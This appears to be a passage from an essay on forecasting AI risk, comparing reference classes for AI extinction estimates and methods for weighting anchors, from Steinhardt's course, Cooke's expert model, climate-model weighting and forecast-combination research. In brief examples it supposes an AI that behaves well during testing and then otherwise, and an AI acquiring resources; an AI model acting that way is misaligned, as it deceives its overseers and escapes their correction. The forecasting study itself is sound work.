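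Their main argument is that training an AI resembles a brain learning from reward more than it resembles the selection of genes, because training directly adjusts the network that does the thinking. Evolution shaped thoughts only indirectly. It selected genes, the genes built a brain with certain rewards (sweet food is pleasant, injury hurts), and that brain then learned its values from experience. A genome is also tiny compared with a brain or a large neural network, and experience with ML suggests that the number of adjustable parts strongly affects how a system learns.

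The critics add that evolution could not have made people value inclusive genetic fitness. No early human had the concept, so people didn't vary in how much they cared about it, and evolution had no differences to select among. An AI trained on human writing will have learned the concepts its developers care about. This is a strong reason not to treat evolution's failure as typical, but it doesn't show that training will make an AI value the right one of the many concepts it has learned.

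One proponent of the argument gave rough figures for this question: about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to evolution and 36% to everything else, including economics, game theory and current ML. The proponent later moved a lot of weight to current ML after learning more deep learning theory. In the original figures, human learning has 15 times the weight of evolution, whereas Steinhardt gives humans 0.6 times the weight of evolution. Some of this gap exists because Steinhardt's list is about future ML systems in general, while the other is only about how training shapes values.

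A reader of the 60% estimate objected that evolution built the machinery with which humans learn, so one can't treat evolution as a separate 4%. The reader imagined a snake with human-level intelligence that grows up among people and takes chemistry classes, and asked whether it would end up 96% aligned with humanity. The estimate's proponent agreed that the snake would probably learn very different values, because it would have different rewards, but explained that the 4% measured how much one can learn about AI by studying evolution, not how much of human nature comes from genes.

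That answer is reasonable, but the snake example does show a weakness in the human anchor. The people we have studied all have roughly the same built-in rewards, so studying them shows how values vary with experience when rewards hardly vary. AI developers choose the rewards themselves, and may choose ones that no human brain has. Comparisons between species give at least some evidence about what different rewards do. Human learning seems the better anchor by a wide margin for predicting how reliably a given reward produces given values, but 15 to 1 looks too high for predicting what a very unusual reward would produce.

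### Does an AI catastrophe have a reference class?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no reference class is good enough for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates. They accept that every forecast involves some choice of class, and treat the difficulty of choosing as a matter of degree. For car accidents, choosing another set of past drivers might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is tolerable. The choice is harder for political events, and much harder for extinction from AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

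Zachary Freitas Groff had already tried to collect such classes. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, estimated the chance that superhuman AI will cause human extinction by 2070, and reached figures from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The averages for individual classes are also far apart:

| Reference class | What it measures | Weighted average |
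|---|---|---|
| New, more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Chance that one causes extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills everyone | 0.07% |
| Other known threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

The highest figure is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas Groff weighted the classes partly by intuition and considers the results a starting point that people should adjust. The results show that concern about extinction needn't rest on pure speculation. But they support Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point, because someone who wanted a frightening or reassuring number could get it by choosing a row.

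Even one class can give very different answers depending on how its history is counted, as the row on inventions shows. No invention has caused human extinction, but that doesn't make the chance zero. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* offers a rule of thumb: if something has had *n* opportunities to happen and never has, its chance of happening next time is 1/(*n* + 2). With a hundred threatening inventions behind us, the next would have about a 1% chance of causing extinction. If one sorts those hundred into ten categories, such as explosives and pathogens, the next category would have about an 8% chance. Freitas Groff used a similar formula and got figures from 0.6% to 6.3%.

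Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record could make up for the lack of a reference class. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, but the second never reports less than 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take around a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, or about a hundred million under a logarithmic score. Similarly, an anchor could do very well on ordinary questions about AI and still greatly exaggerate the chance of rare disasters, and nobody could tell from its record.

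Defenders of subjective probability reply that people have to make decisions about unprecedented events anyway. The writer Scott Alexander has argued that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree. Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, responds directly to their essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that probabilities help people communicate their expectations with more nuance and reason about things that have no clear reference class. Probabilities help communication even when the numbers are poor, since two officials who both call a disaster "unlikely" may be thinking of 10% and 0.01%.

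The strongest reply, and the one most relevant to policy, came from a reader of the original essay. The reader argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary, yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is, and that it would probably increase the danger. A government that declines to act is also relying on some view of how likely the disaster is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the state bears the burden of proof only when it limits people's freedom, because it then owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. Whether one agrees depends at least as much on political philosophy as on statistics, since people who would bear the risk could say that they are owed a justification too.

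A government can first check whether its decision depends on the choice of class. Requiring companies to report serious incidents might be worthwhile even if the chance of extinction is only 0.03%, near the low end of Freitas Groff's averages, so the government would not need to settle on a class. Halting development for a decade might be worthwhile at 4% but not at 0.03%, so those who favor a halt should be able to defend their choice of class. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies that work across a range of estimates, which is sensible whatever one thinks of the rest of their argument.

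Their objection is much weaker against most of what Steinhardt wanted to forecast. They think forecasts of AI milestones are useful, because such events are common enough to show who is good at predicting them. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more generally that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, even though they can't solve it for an individual case. One patient's outcome will rarely show which of two conflicting methods was right, but if the methods give ten thousand patients average probabilities of 20% and 40%, counting the outcomes will show that at least one method is wrong, and by how much. Forecasters could use a few hundred questions about next year's AI systems to check in a similar way whether they have sorted their anchors well.

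## How can a weight be calculated instead of guessed?

To calculate a weight, a forecaster breaks an anchor's reliability into smaller parts, such as the number of past cases and how closely they resemble the new one, instead of judging it all at once. Some of those parts can come from data. Steinhardt's forecasting course teaches this with a question about a book.

### A book's chance of staying in the top three

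The question was whether *Will*, the actor Will Smith's autobiography, would be among Amazon's three best-selling nonfiction books in the week of November 21, 2021. It had ranked seventh two weeks earlier, when it had just come out, and first the week after that. Steinhardt copied six weeks of rankings by hand and found four reference classes, none of them very good. The largest had 15 cases but was the least like *Will*, and the closest match had only two.

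| Books that were... | In the top 3 a week later | Score | Bias | Mismatch | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the top 3 | 5 of 15 | 6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.026 | 51% |
| first | 1 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 26% |
| in the top 3, after a week in the top 8 | 1 of 4 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.073 | 18% |
| first, after a week in the top 8 | 1 of 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.255 | 5% |

Steinhardt began by giving each class a score out of ten for how good it seemed, and used the scores as weights:

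$$\frac{6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{5} + 3.5 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{6 + 4 + 3.5 + 2} = 0.30$$

(He first lists the two middle scores as 3.5 and 3, which would give 0.31.)

A score like this mixes up mismatch with the luck of a small sample. The more careful version estimates these separately. Let $f_i$ be the fraction observed in class $i$, from $N_i$ cases. Steinhardt assumes that the true rate in the class differs from *Will*'s true probability by a bias $b_i$, which he can guess and subtract, plus a mismatch of typical size $m_i$ in an unknown direction. Luck adds a sampling error, so the total variance $v_i$ is

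$$v_i = m_i^2 + \frac{f_i(1-f_i)}{N_i - 1}$$

The forecast is then an average of the corrected fractions, each weighted by one over its variance:

$$\frac{\sum_i (f_i - b_i)/v_i}{\sum_i 1/v_i} = 0.34$$

The bias correction accounts for the whole increase from 0.30 to 0.34, although the new weights make the result look more rigorous. The original scores out of ten would also have given 0.34 with the correction, while the new weights would have given 0.29 without it. The correction rests on Steinhardt's guess that *Will*, having come first, should do ten percentage points better than a typical book in the top three. The guess is sensible, but the little data he had suggested the opposite, since only one of the five books that had come first was still in the top three a week later.

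The formula also treats the four classes as independent, although every book that came first was also in the top three. Steinhardt therefore took some weight away from the second class by feel and ended up at 0.36. (Halving its weight has about that effect.)

A colleague on the course staff noticed that autobiographies often stay in the top three for a while and that readers had received this one especially well. The colleague gave a probability well above 50%, and the book did stay. One success doesn't prove that 0.36 was a bad forecast, since events with a 36% chance often happen. But all of Steinhardt's refinements together moved the forecast by only six points, while one fact about the genre moved the colleague's by at least twice as much. Steinhardt concludes that it's usually better to set the weights by intuition, keeping the two kinds of error in mind, and to spend the time saved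 looking at the problem from other angles. The overview in *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes* makes a similar point about forecasting in general. Once people have had some training in stating probabilities, their large errors come mainly from missing an important consideration, such as a backlog in reporting Covid cases, rather than from mistakes in statistics.

The same applies to anchors. In the earlier example of a company withdrawing a model, changing the ratio of the weights from 2:1 to 2.3:1 lowers the forecast from 20% to 19%. Learning that a company had nearly withdrawn such a model last year would probably matter more, and it would change the estimates from both anchors.

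In another lecture, Steinhardt applied both versions to the chance that Joe Biden would die in office, using records from five countries. Guessed weights gave a death rate of 0.8% a year and the model gave 0.64%, or about 3.2% and 2.5% over a full term. He adds that usually either mismatch or luck accounts for most of the error, so a forecaster only needs a decent estimate of the larger one. For the class with two books, luck alone produces a typical error of 50 points, so it hardly matters whether the mismatch is 7 points or 10. The formula needs adjusting when something has never happened. No American president has died in office since 1970, so the observed fraction is zero and the formula wrongly gives a sampling error of zero. Steinhardt suggests an error of roughly $1/N$, or perhaps half that, which here is one or two percentage points. Forecasters of AI will often need this adjustment,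 because many of the events they care about have never happened.

### Why one over the variance?

Steinhardt and Jagadeesan, in *Combining Forecasts (Part 2)*, derive the rule from a few assumptions. Suppose several estimates $X_i$ of the same quantity are each right on average, with typical errors $\sigma_i$, and the errors are unrelated. Any weights that add up to 1 give a combination that is also right on average. Its variance is

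$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i X_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The best weights make this as small as possible. Moving a little weight from estimate $j$ to estimate $i$ changes the variance in proportion to $w_i\sigma_i^2 - w_j\sigma_j^2$. If that difference isn't zero, moving weight in one direction or the other will help, so at the optimum $w_i\sigma_i^2$ must be the same for every estimate. Hence

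$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}$$

With typical errors of 0.1 and 0.2, the weights are in the ratio 100 to 25, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The combination has a typical error of 0.089, only slightly below the stronger estimate's 0.1. A forecaster who has no list of past errors can estimate $\sigma$ as roughly half the width of a 70% confidence range.

Steinhardt finds these weights too aggressive and in practice uses something closer to $1/\sigma_i$, which would give shares of 0.67 and 0.33 here. His reason is that errors are rarely independent, but he isn't sure this is right, since under some assumptions dependence calls for even more weight on the better estimates. A better reason for caution is that the $\sigma$'s are usually guesses, and squaring them exaggerates any mistake.

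The method needs a bias, a mismatch and a sample for each anchor used to forecast ML. Current ML provides the most data. A forecaster can take the trends as of 2023, extend them to 2025, and measure the error. Corporations and animals provide samples for many questions, such as how often employees hide their mistakes, but nobody has data on how far an employee's behavior differs from a future AI system's. A perfect optimizer provides no sample, so $N = 0$, the sampling term has no meaning, and the forecaster can only guess the mismatch.

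That guess can determine the forecast. Suppose the 10% from current ML comes from 2 withdrawals among 20 earlier models, with a mismatch of 0.1, so its variance is about 0.015. The perfect optimizer gives 40%. The combined forecast is 28% if the perfect optimizer's mismatch is 0.1, 18% if it is 0.2, and 14% if it is 0.3. A forecaster could choose any of these mismatches without contradicting any data. The calculation still requires a guess, but it is useful because "how far off are arguments like this?" is easier to discuss than "does this anchor deserve a 2?"

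### When two estimates share their errors

Two anchors can easily be wrong for the same reason. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study what this does to the weights, starting from a formula that Bates and Granger derived in 1969. If the errors of two estimates have correlation $\rho$, the best weight for the first is

$$w_1 = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

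and the second gets the rest. The table applies this to a stronger estimate with a typical error of 0.1 and a weaker one with a typical error of 0.2. The third column shows the forecast if the stronger estimate is 10% and the weaker one is 40%.

| Correlation | Weight of the weaker estimate | Combined forecast | Typical error in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 16% | 0.089 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 14% | 0.097 |
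| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 0.100 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0% | 0.089 |

The weaker estimate becomes useless when the correlation equals the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, here 0.5. Above that point its weight is negative, because the two estimates tend to miss in the same direction and the weaker one usually misses by more. If the weaker estimate is higher than the stronger one, both are probably too high, so the best forecast is below both. The distance between them helps determine how far below.

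Negative weights can produce absurd probabilities. In the last row, estimates of 10% and 40% combine to 0%, and estimates of 5% and 40% would combine to a negative probability. The weights are also very sensitive to their inputs when two estimates are nearly equally good and highly correlated. With errors of 0.10 and 0.11 and a correlation of 0.95, the weaker estimate gets a weight of −0.38. If the forecaster has mixed up which estimate is weaker, that weight should have been 1.38. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero, which Radchenko and colleagues find often helps because it makes the weights more stable. They also find that zero is an arbitrary limit and that a tuned one can do better, though tuning requires a long series of past forecasts.

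With more than two estimates, the best weights are proportional to $S^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, where $S$ is a table of the variances and covariances of all the errors and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This formula solves the problem of splitting an anchor. In the earlier example, replacing one perfect optimizer with three similar ones raised the forecast from 20% to 28%. That is right if the three have unrelated errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and none with the errors of current ML, the formula gives 21%. If they are perfectly correlated, it gives 20%, the same as before the split.

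For Steinhardt's nine anchors, $S$ contains nine variances and 36 correlations. Estimating a correlation requires a set of resolved questions that forecasters have answered from each anchor separately, and no such set seems to exist for most of the 36 pairs. Even if twenty such questions gave an estimated correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8, and the right weight for the weaker estimate in the table could be anywhere from 0.18 to −0.28. Forecasters are probably better off using the formula to check their intuitions about overlap than to compute weights.

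### Testing experts on questions with known answers

An imaginary optimizer has no track record, but the people who reason about it can acquire one. The risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1988, now called the classical model, which weights experts by their results on a short test. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works:

1. Analysts write the target questions that they want answered, plus perhaps ten calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to these, but the analysts do or soon will.
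2. For each question, every expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, then one for 50% and one for 95%.
3. The analysts score each expert's statistical accuracy, meaning how well those percentages match where the true values fell.
4. They also score how informative each expert is, since a narrow range is more useful than a wide one.
5. They multiply the two scores, give a weight of zero to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and combine the remaining experts' forecasts by linear pooling.

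The accuracy score comes from a standard statistical test, which Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out compactly. The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_k$ are these percentages and $s_k$ are the fractions that actually fell in each bin over $N$ questions, the analyst computes

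$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a $T$ at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that over ten questions, 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in one expert's bins. That expert's $T$ is 0.9 and the score is 0.83. If a second expert's counts are 3, 3, 2 and 2, $T$ is 10.6 and the score is 0.014. The first expert's accuracy score is about 60 times the second's. Information scores within a study typically differ only by a factor of about three, so the second expert can't make up the difference by giving narrower ranges.

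Calculated weights are far more unequal than Steinhardt's. In one study, analysts asked nine specialists what the Great Lakes would have been worth for fishing and other uses if ships had never brought in invasive species. Nobody can check those answers, so the analysts also tested the specialists on thirteen questions about catches, spending and similar quantities for 2006, which official reports later answered. The accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of the nine specialists received any weight. Across 33 studies with about 320 experts, only 87 experts scored above 0.05, and in 15 of the studies a single expert got all the weight.

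Cooke's method could work for anchors if forecasters replaced the experts. A researcher could randomly assign forecasters to anchors, tell each to reason only from the assigned anchor, and score them on questions about ML systems due out in the next few months. Such questions are easy to find and come from the right field. They also concern the future, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes questions about the future as preferable to questions about the past. With several forecasters per anchor, the researcher could begin to separate the quality of an anchor from the skill of the people using it.

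Some anchors are harder to score because they don't imply an answer. The idea of a perfect optimizer may suggest that an AI would try to acquire resources, but it doesn't suggest a value that next year's coding score has a 5% chance of falling below. Forecasters assigned to it would have to extend the trend, so their scores would mostly measure the current-ML anchor. Questions about whether systems acquire resources would suit them better, but there are fewer of those, and the answers for today's systems may not hold for much more capable ones. Colson and Cooke warn that readers who don't believe the test predicts performance on the target questions will reject the weights. They also cite a general limit on expert judgment, which isn't appropriate where a field has no related measurements, as with the behavior of a god. The toxicity of a new substance in humans is a good target, partly because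 people can measure its effects on other animals. Future ML systems are similar in that we can test today's systems, but we may have no comparable measurements for a perfect optimizer.

The accuracy score also assumes that the test questions are independent, but one surprise can affect many answers at once. Calleo reanalyzed three studies whose questions asked for similar quantities in different regions and periods, and estimated that their 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Strong dependence between questions can make well-calibrated experts appear badly calibrated. In the worst of Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected 68%. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of questions carries no more information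 than about 15 independent ones.

ML questions probably have this problem too, because the overall pace of progress affects nearly all of them. If models improve faster than expected, results on twenty benchmarks will all be high, and anyone who expected slower progress will seem to have made twenty mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, correcting for dependence made the scores more meaningful but didn't improve the forecasts, so the correction is most useful for judging how strong the evidence against an anchor is.

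Colson and Cooke advise against the much easier method of asking experts to rate one another, because in a review of six panels the ratings matched experience and publication records but not actual performance. A forecaster who gives an anchor a large weight because eminent researchers favor it makes a similar mistake.

### How climate scientists weight their models

Climate scientists face a problem closer to the one Steinhardt was thinking about. They have dozens of models that project different amounts of warming from the same emissions, and they need to forecast conditions that nobody has observed. Traditionally, they give each model equal weight, an approach they call model democracy. *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* (Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues, 2017) argues that this is hard to defend for some questions. Some of the models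 it examined had almost no Arctic sea ice in the present day, while others had more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Many models also share computer code, so some are close to duplicates.

They give model $i$ the weight

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{-D_i^2/\sigma_D^2}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-S_{ij}^2/\sigma_S^2}}$$

Here $D_i$ is the distance between model $i$'s output and past observations, and $S_{ij}$ is the distance between the outputs of models $i$ and $j$. The numerator is larger for models that fit the observations better. If one model is at a distance of $\sigma_D$ and another is twice as far away, the first gets about 20 times as much weight. The denominator is larger for models that have near copies. It is about 1 for a model unlike any other and 2 for each of two identical models, so submitting the same model twice doesn't increase its total weight.

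The scientists have to choose $\sigma_D$ and $\sigma_S$, and a small $\sigma_D$ puts nearly all the weight on a few models. They choose it with a perfect-model test. They pretend that one model is the real world, weight the others by how well they match its past, and check whether the weighted range contains its future. They repeat this for every model. A 90% range should contain the answer about 90% of the time. If it does so less often, the weighting is too aggressive. Knutti and colleagues chose a $\sigma_D$ of 0.37 for sea ice. When they kept only one model per institution, the test gave 0.57, which would make the ranges about 20% wider. They acknowledge that these choices, and the choice of which observations to compare, are partly subjective. They also think the weights should depend on the question, since a model that is good at one thing can be poor at another.

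*Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to 33 newer models. Under high emissions, weighting lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, because several of the hottest models fit the past badly. The best-fitting model got about four times an equal share of the weight, and the worst three got less than a twentieth of an equal share. The team then tested the method by treating 27 older models as if they were the real world. The weights improved the projections by about 17% on average but made them worse in about 15% of cases, usually because the model standing in for the real world resembled one group of models in the past and another in the future.

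This risk comes with any method that learns weights from the past. As *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) explains, such schemes estimate the weights on historical data and apply them unchanged to the future, which helps only if the relationship between past fit and future change carries over. Researchers also still argue about what to compare the models with. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for favoring models that agree with official estimates of how sensitive the climate is, and weights them by their fit to observations instead. (Weighting ML anchors by how well they agree with expert opinion would have the same flaw.)

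Climate scientists haven't settled on a way to calculate weights for their models. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reports that equal weighting persists despite growing evidence against it, and that there is no consensus on how to use present observations to constrain projections more broadly. The benchmark reserves all observations after 2015 as a test, because the developers of the current physics-based models didn't have them. In a simplified simulation, adding that decade of data to the record roughly halved the variance of the warming projected for 2050. But the paper treats it as a hypothesis still to be tested that models with better scores on the reserved data will also project 2050 better. Climate scientists can draw on known physical laws, long records and dozens of working models, so forecasters of AI should not expect to do better soon.

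A forecaster could calculate some of these inputs for anchors, because there are plenty of observations of ML systems. They could measure $D_i$ by checking what each anchor implies about today's systems, and $S_{ij}$ by counting how often two anchors imply the same thing. But a climate model computes its own output for 1980, whatever its developers know about that year, while an anchor produces no predictions until somebody reasons from it. That person already knows how today's systems behave, so almost any anchor can seem to have predicted them. Forecasts written down in advance avoid this problem, which makes them the best material for updating the weights. There is also no good equivalent of the perfect-model test, because machine learning has only one history to test against, instead of the 27 pretend worlds that Brunner and colleagues used.

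Even perfect measurements of today's systems might not separate the anchors that matter most. In the example of the withdrawn model, the perfect optimizer predicts good behavior during testing, and current ML may predict it too, for more ordinary reasons. If a forecaster compares the two only with test results, both fit equally well and get equal weights. The formula would treat them as near copies, although one gives 10% and the other 40% for what happens next. Knutti and colleagues think going back to equal weights may be the safest option when nobody knows which observations are relevant to a projection.

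## Do unequal weights forecast better than a plain average?

A plain average gives every forecast the same weight, so forecasters don't have to estimate any weights. Researchers have compared it with calculated weights for more than fifty years, and it has been surprisingly hard to beat. Calculated weights tend to be more accurate when there are plenty of past outcomes to estimate them from, or when some forecasts are much worse than others. Forecasters who use anchors for machine learning have few past outcomes, but their anchors may well differ a lot in quality.

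### Why averaging helps

The Brier score, the squared penalty mentioned earlier, counts an outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier example of a company withdrawing a model, the probability was 10% using current ML as the anchor and 40% using the perfect optimizer, so the plain average is 25%.

| Outcome | Penalty for 10% | Penalty for 40% | Average of these penalties | Penalty for 25% |
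|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.585 | 0.5625 |
| No withdrawal | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.085 | 0.0625 |

The averaged forecast beats the average penalty by 0.0225 whatever happens. For any two forecasts $p$ and $q$ and any outcome $x$,

$$\frac{(p-x)^2 + (q-x)^2}{2} - \left(\frac{p+q}{2} - x\right)^2 = \left(\frac{p-q}{2}\right)^2$$

The right-hand side is never negative, and it grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. The same kind of result holds for any convex penalty, meaning one whose graph curves upward. Steinhardt (2025), in *Lectures 7-8*, gives convexity as a reason to average, for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. (The slides print the Brier inequality the wrong way round.)

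Convexity doesn't favor equal weights over others. Weights of 2:1 give a forecast of 20%, whose penalty is 0.02 lower than the average of the individual forecasts' penalties under the same weights. An average can also do worse than the best single forecast, as it does here if there is no withdrawal. But the best forecaster usually changes from question to question, so the average ranks higher as questions accumulate. *Lecture 8* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes an exercise in which the class average ranked about a third of the way down the class on one question, but in the top 8% over five.

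### Fitted weights against equal weights

In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights calculated from each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), one of their procedures starts by giving each forecast a weight of 0.5. Much of the later research is about whether it is worth using unequal weights instead.

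Some of the evidence comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways of combining test scores, grades and similar information to make predictions about people. The last four columns show correlations between predictions and actual outcomes, so higher is better.

| Prediction | People | Predictors | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
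|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients: neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Researchers fitted the weights on some of the people and tested them on others. Fitting helped with 861 patients but not with the much smaller groups of students. Dawes reports that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal ones. If the same rule held for anchors, a forecaster with nine anchors would need 135 to 180 resolved questions.

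Even random weights did as well as the judges or better, provided that each predictor counted in the right direction. Dawes explains this by a "flat maximum", meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.8. Experts were still essential for choosing the predictors and knowing whether a high value of each was good or bad.

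A correlation measures how well a method ranks cases, not whether its probabilities are too high. Equal weights might correctly rank twenty possible AI failures from most to least likely while giving each one twice its true probability. Dawes's results are therefore more encouraging for someone choosing which failures to study first than for someone who needs a probability.

Economists reached similar conclusions when combining forecasts of the same quantity. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, reviewed more than 200 works and found that the simple average was often the best method or nearly the best. Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, used quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, with up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were on average worse than forecasts based only on a country's past growth, while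 combinations were often better. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, depended least on how well each predictor had done recently. Stock and Watson called the repeated success of simple combinations over more sophisticated ones the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the more sophisticated weights should forecast better.

Unequal weights do sometimes beat a plain average. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in another paper called *The Combination of Forecasts*, tried five ways of estimating weights, and two of them beat the plain average. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters and found that few methods beat the plain average for growth and unemployment, though the evidence of gains was stronger for inflation. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*,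 report that a method that learned how to weight nine models from 42 features of each data series came second overall in the M4 contest, which had 100,000 series. But an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series.

The margins are still small in recent work. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two kinds of forecast, and the network beat their plain average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) found that equal weights did well on average but put no limit on the worst case. Weighting three forecasts by the inverse of their recent errors lowered the average error and reduced the worst-case figure from 9.7% to 2.8%. These weights stayed nearly equal except in the few cases where one forecast was clearly better. This is a good reason to depart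 from equal weights occasionally, when there is strong evidence that one forecast is bad.

The plain average may also look better in this literature than it is. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that researchers usually remove poor forecasts before they compare weights, which leaves candidates of similar quality. They show that adding a poor or redundant forecast can make the average substantially worse. They also suspect publication bias, since people have little reason to emphasize the plain average when it does badly.

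### How a good formula produces bad weights

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in estimating the weights from limited data. Suppose two estimates are right on average and have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 4. If the better estimate gets weight $w$ and the other gets $1-w$, the variance of the combination is $w^2 + 4(1-w)^2$.

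| Share of the better estimate | Variance of the combination |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (the best possible) | 0.80 |
| 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 1.25 |
| 0.33 | 1.89 |
| 0.20 (the best weights reversed) | 2.60 |

Compared with equal weights, the best weights lower the variance by 0.45, but swapping them by mistake raises it by 1.35. A forecaster who knows that one estimate has four times the variance of the other, but isn't sure which, should use 4:1 weights only if they are more than 75% confident about which is better. With 2:1 weights, they need only 64% confidence and still get 80% of the possible gain. Steinhardt's habit of weighting by one over the typical error gives 2:1 here, and this is a better argument for it than his own.

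In this example, estimated weights beat equal weights after only a few outcomes. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the forecaster estimates each variance from past squared errors. With one past error for each estimate, the combination has an average variance of 1.44, which is worse than with equal weights. The average falls to 1.16 with two past errors for each estimate and 0.97 with four.

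The result is very different if the estimates are almost equally good. With variances of 1 and 1.2, the combined estimate has a variance of 0.545 with the best weights and 0.550 with equal weights. The forecaster would need about 120 past errors for each estimate before calculated weights beat equal ones, and even perfect weights would reduce the variance by less than 1%. This would explain much of the puzzle if forecasts that survive screening are usually about this close in quality.

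Weights calculated from past data can also go out of date. Stock and Watson found that the performance of individual predictors varied over time. Even when unequal weights do improve a forecast, the improvement can be hard to detect. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), when two combinations use the same models, variability in those models can easily hide even large differences caused by the weights. A study that finds no advantage for unequal weights may therefore have had too little data to detect one.

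Forecasters can also weight guesses by how confident people are, which is closer to what Steinhardt does with anchors. In his lecture slides, ten people guess the atomic number of cadmium, which is 48, and say how far off they might be. The plain average is 62.5, while weighting each guess by the inverse square of its stated range gives 55.2. The whole improvement comes from one person who guessed 40. That person gave by far the narrowest range and so got 40% of the weight. Without them, the plain average would be 65.0 and the weighted average 65.3. If they had guessed 80 with equal confidence, the weighted average would have been 71.2, much further from 48 than the plain average of 66.5. Weighting by confidence works only if the most confident people are usually closer to the truth.

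### Tetlock's forecasters

The best-known evidence for Steinhardt's claim that successful forecasters average over many worldviews comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In an early forecasting tournament, Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who saw the world through one big idea, from "foxes", who drew on many. Shortform, a book-summary service, reports that the foxes did slightly better than chance, while the hedgehogs did no better and sometimes much worse.

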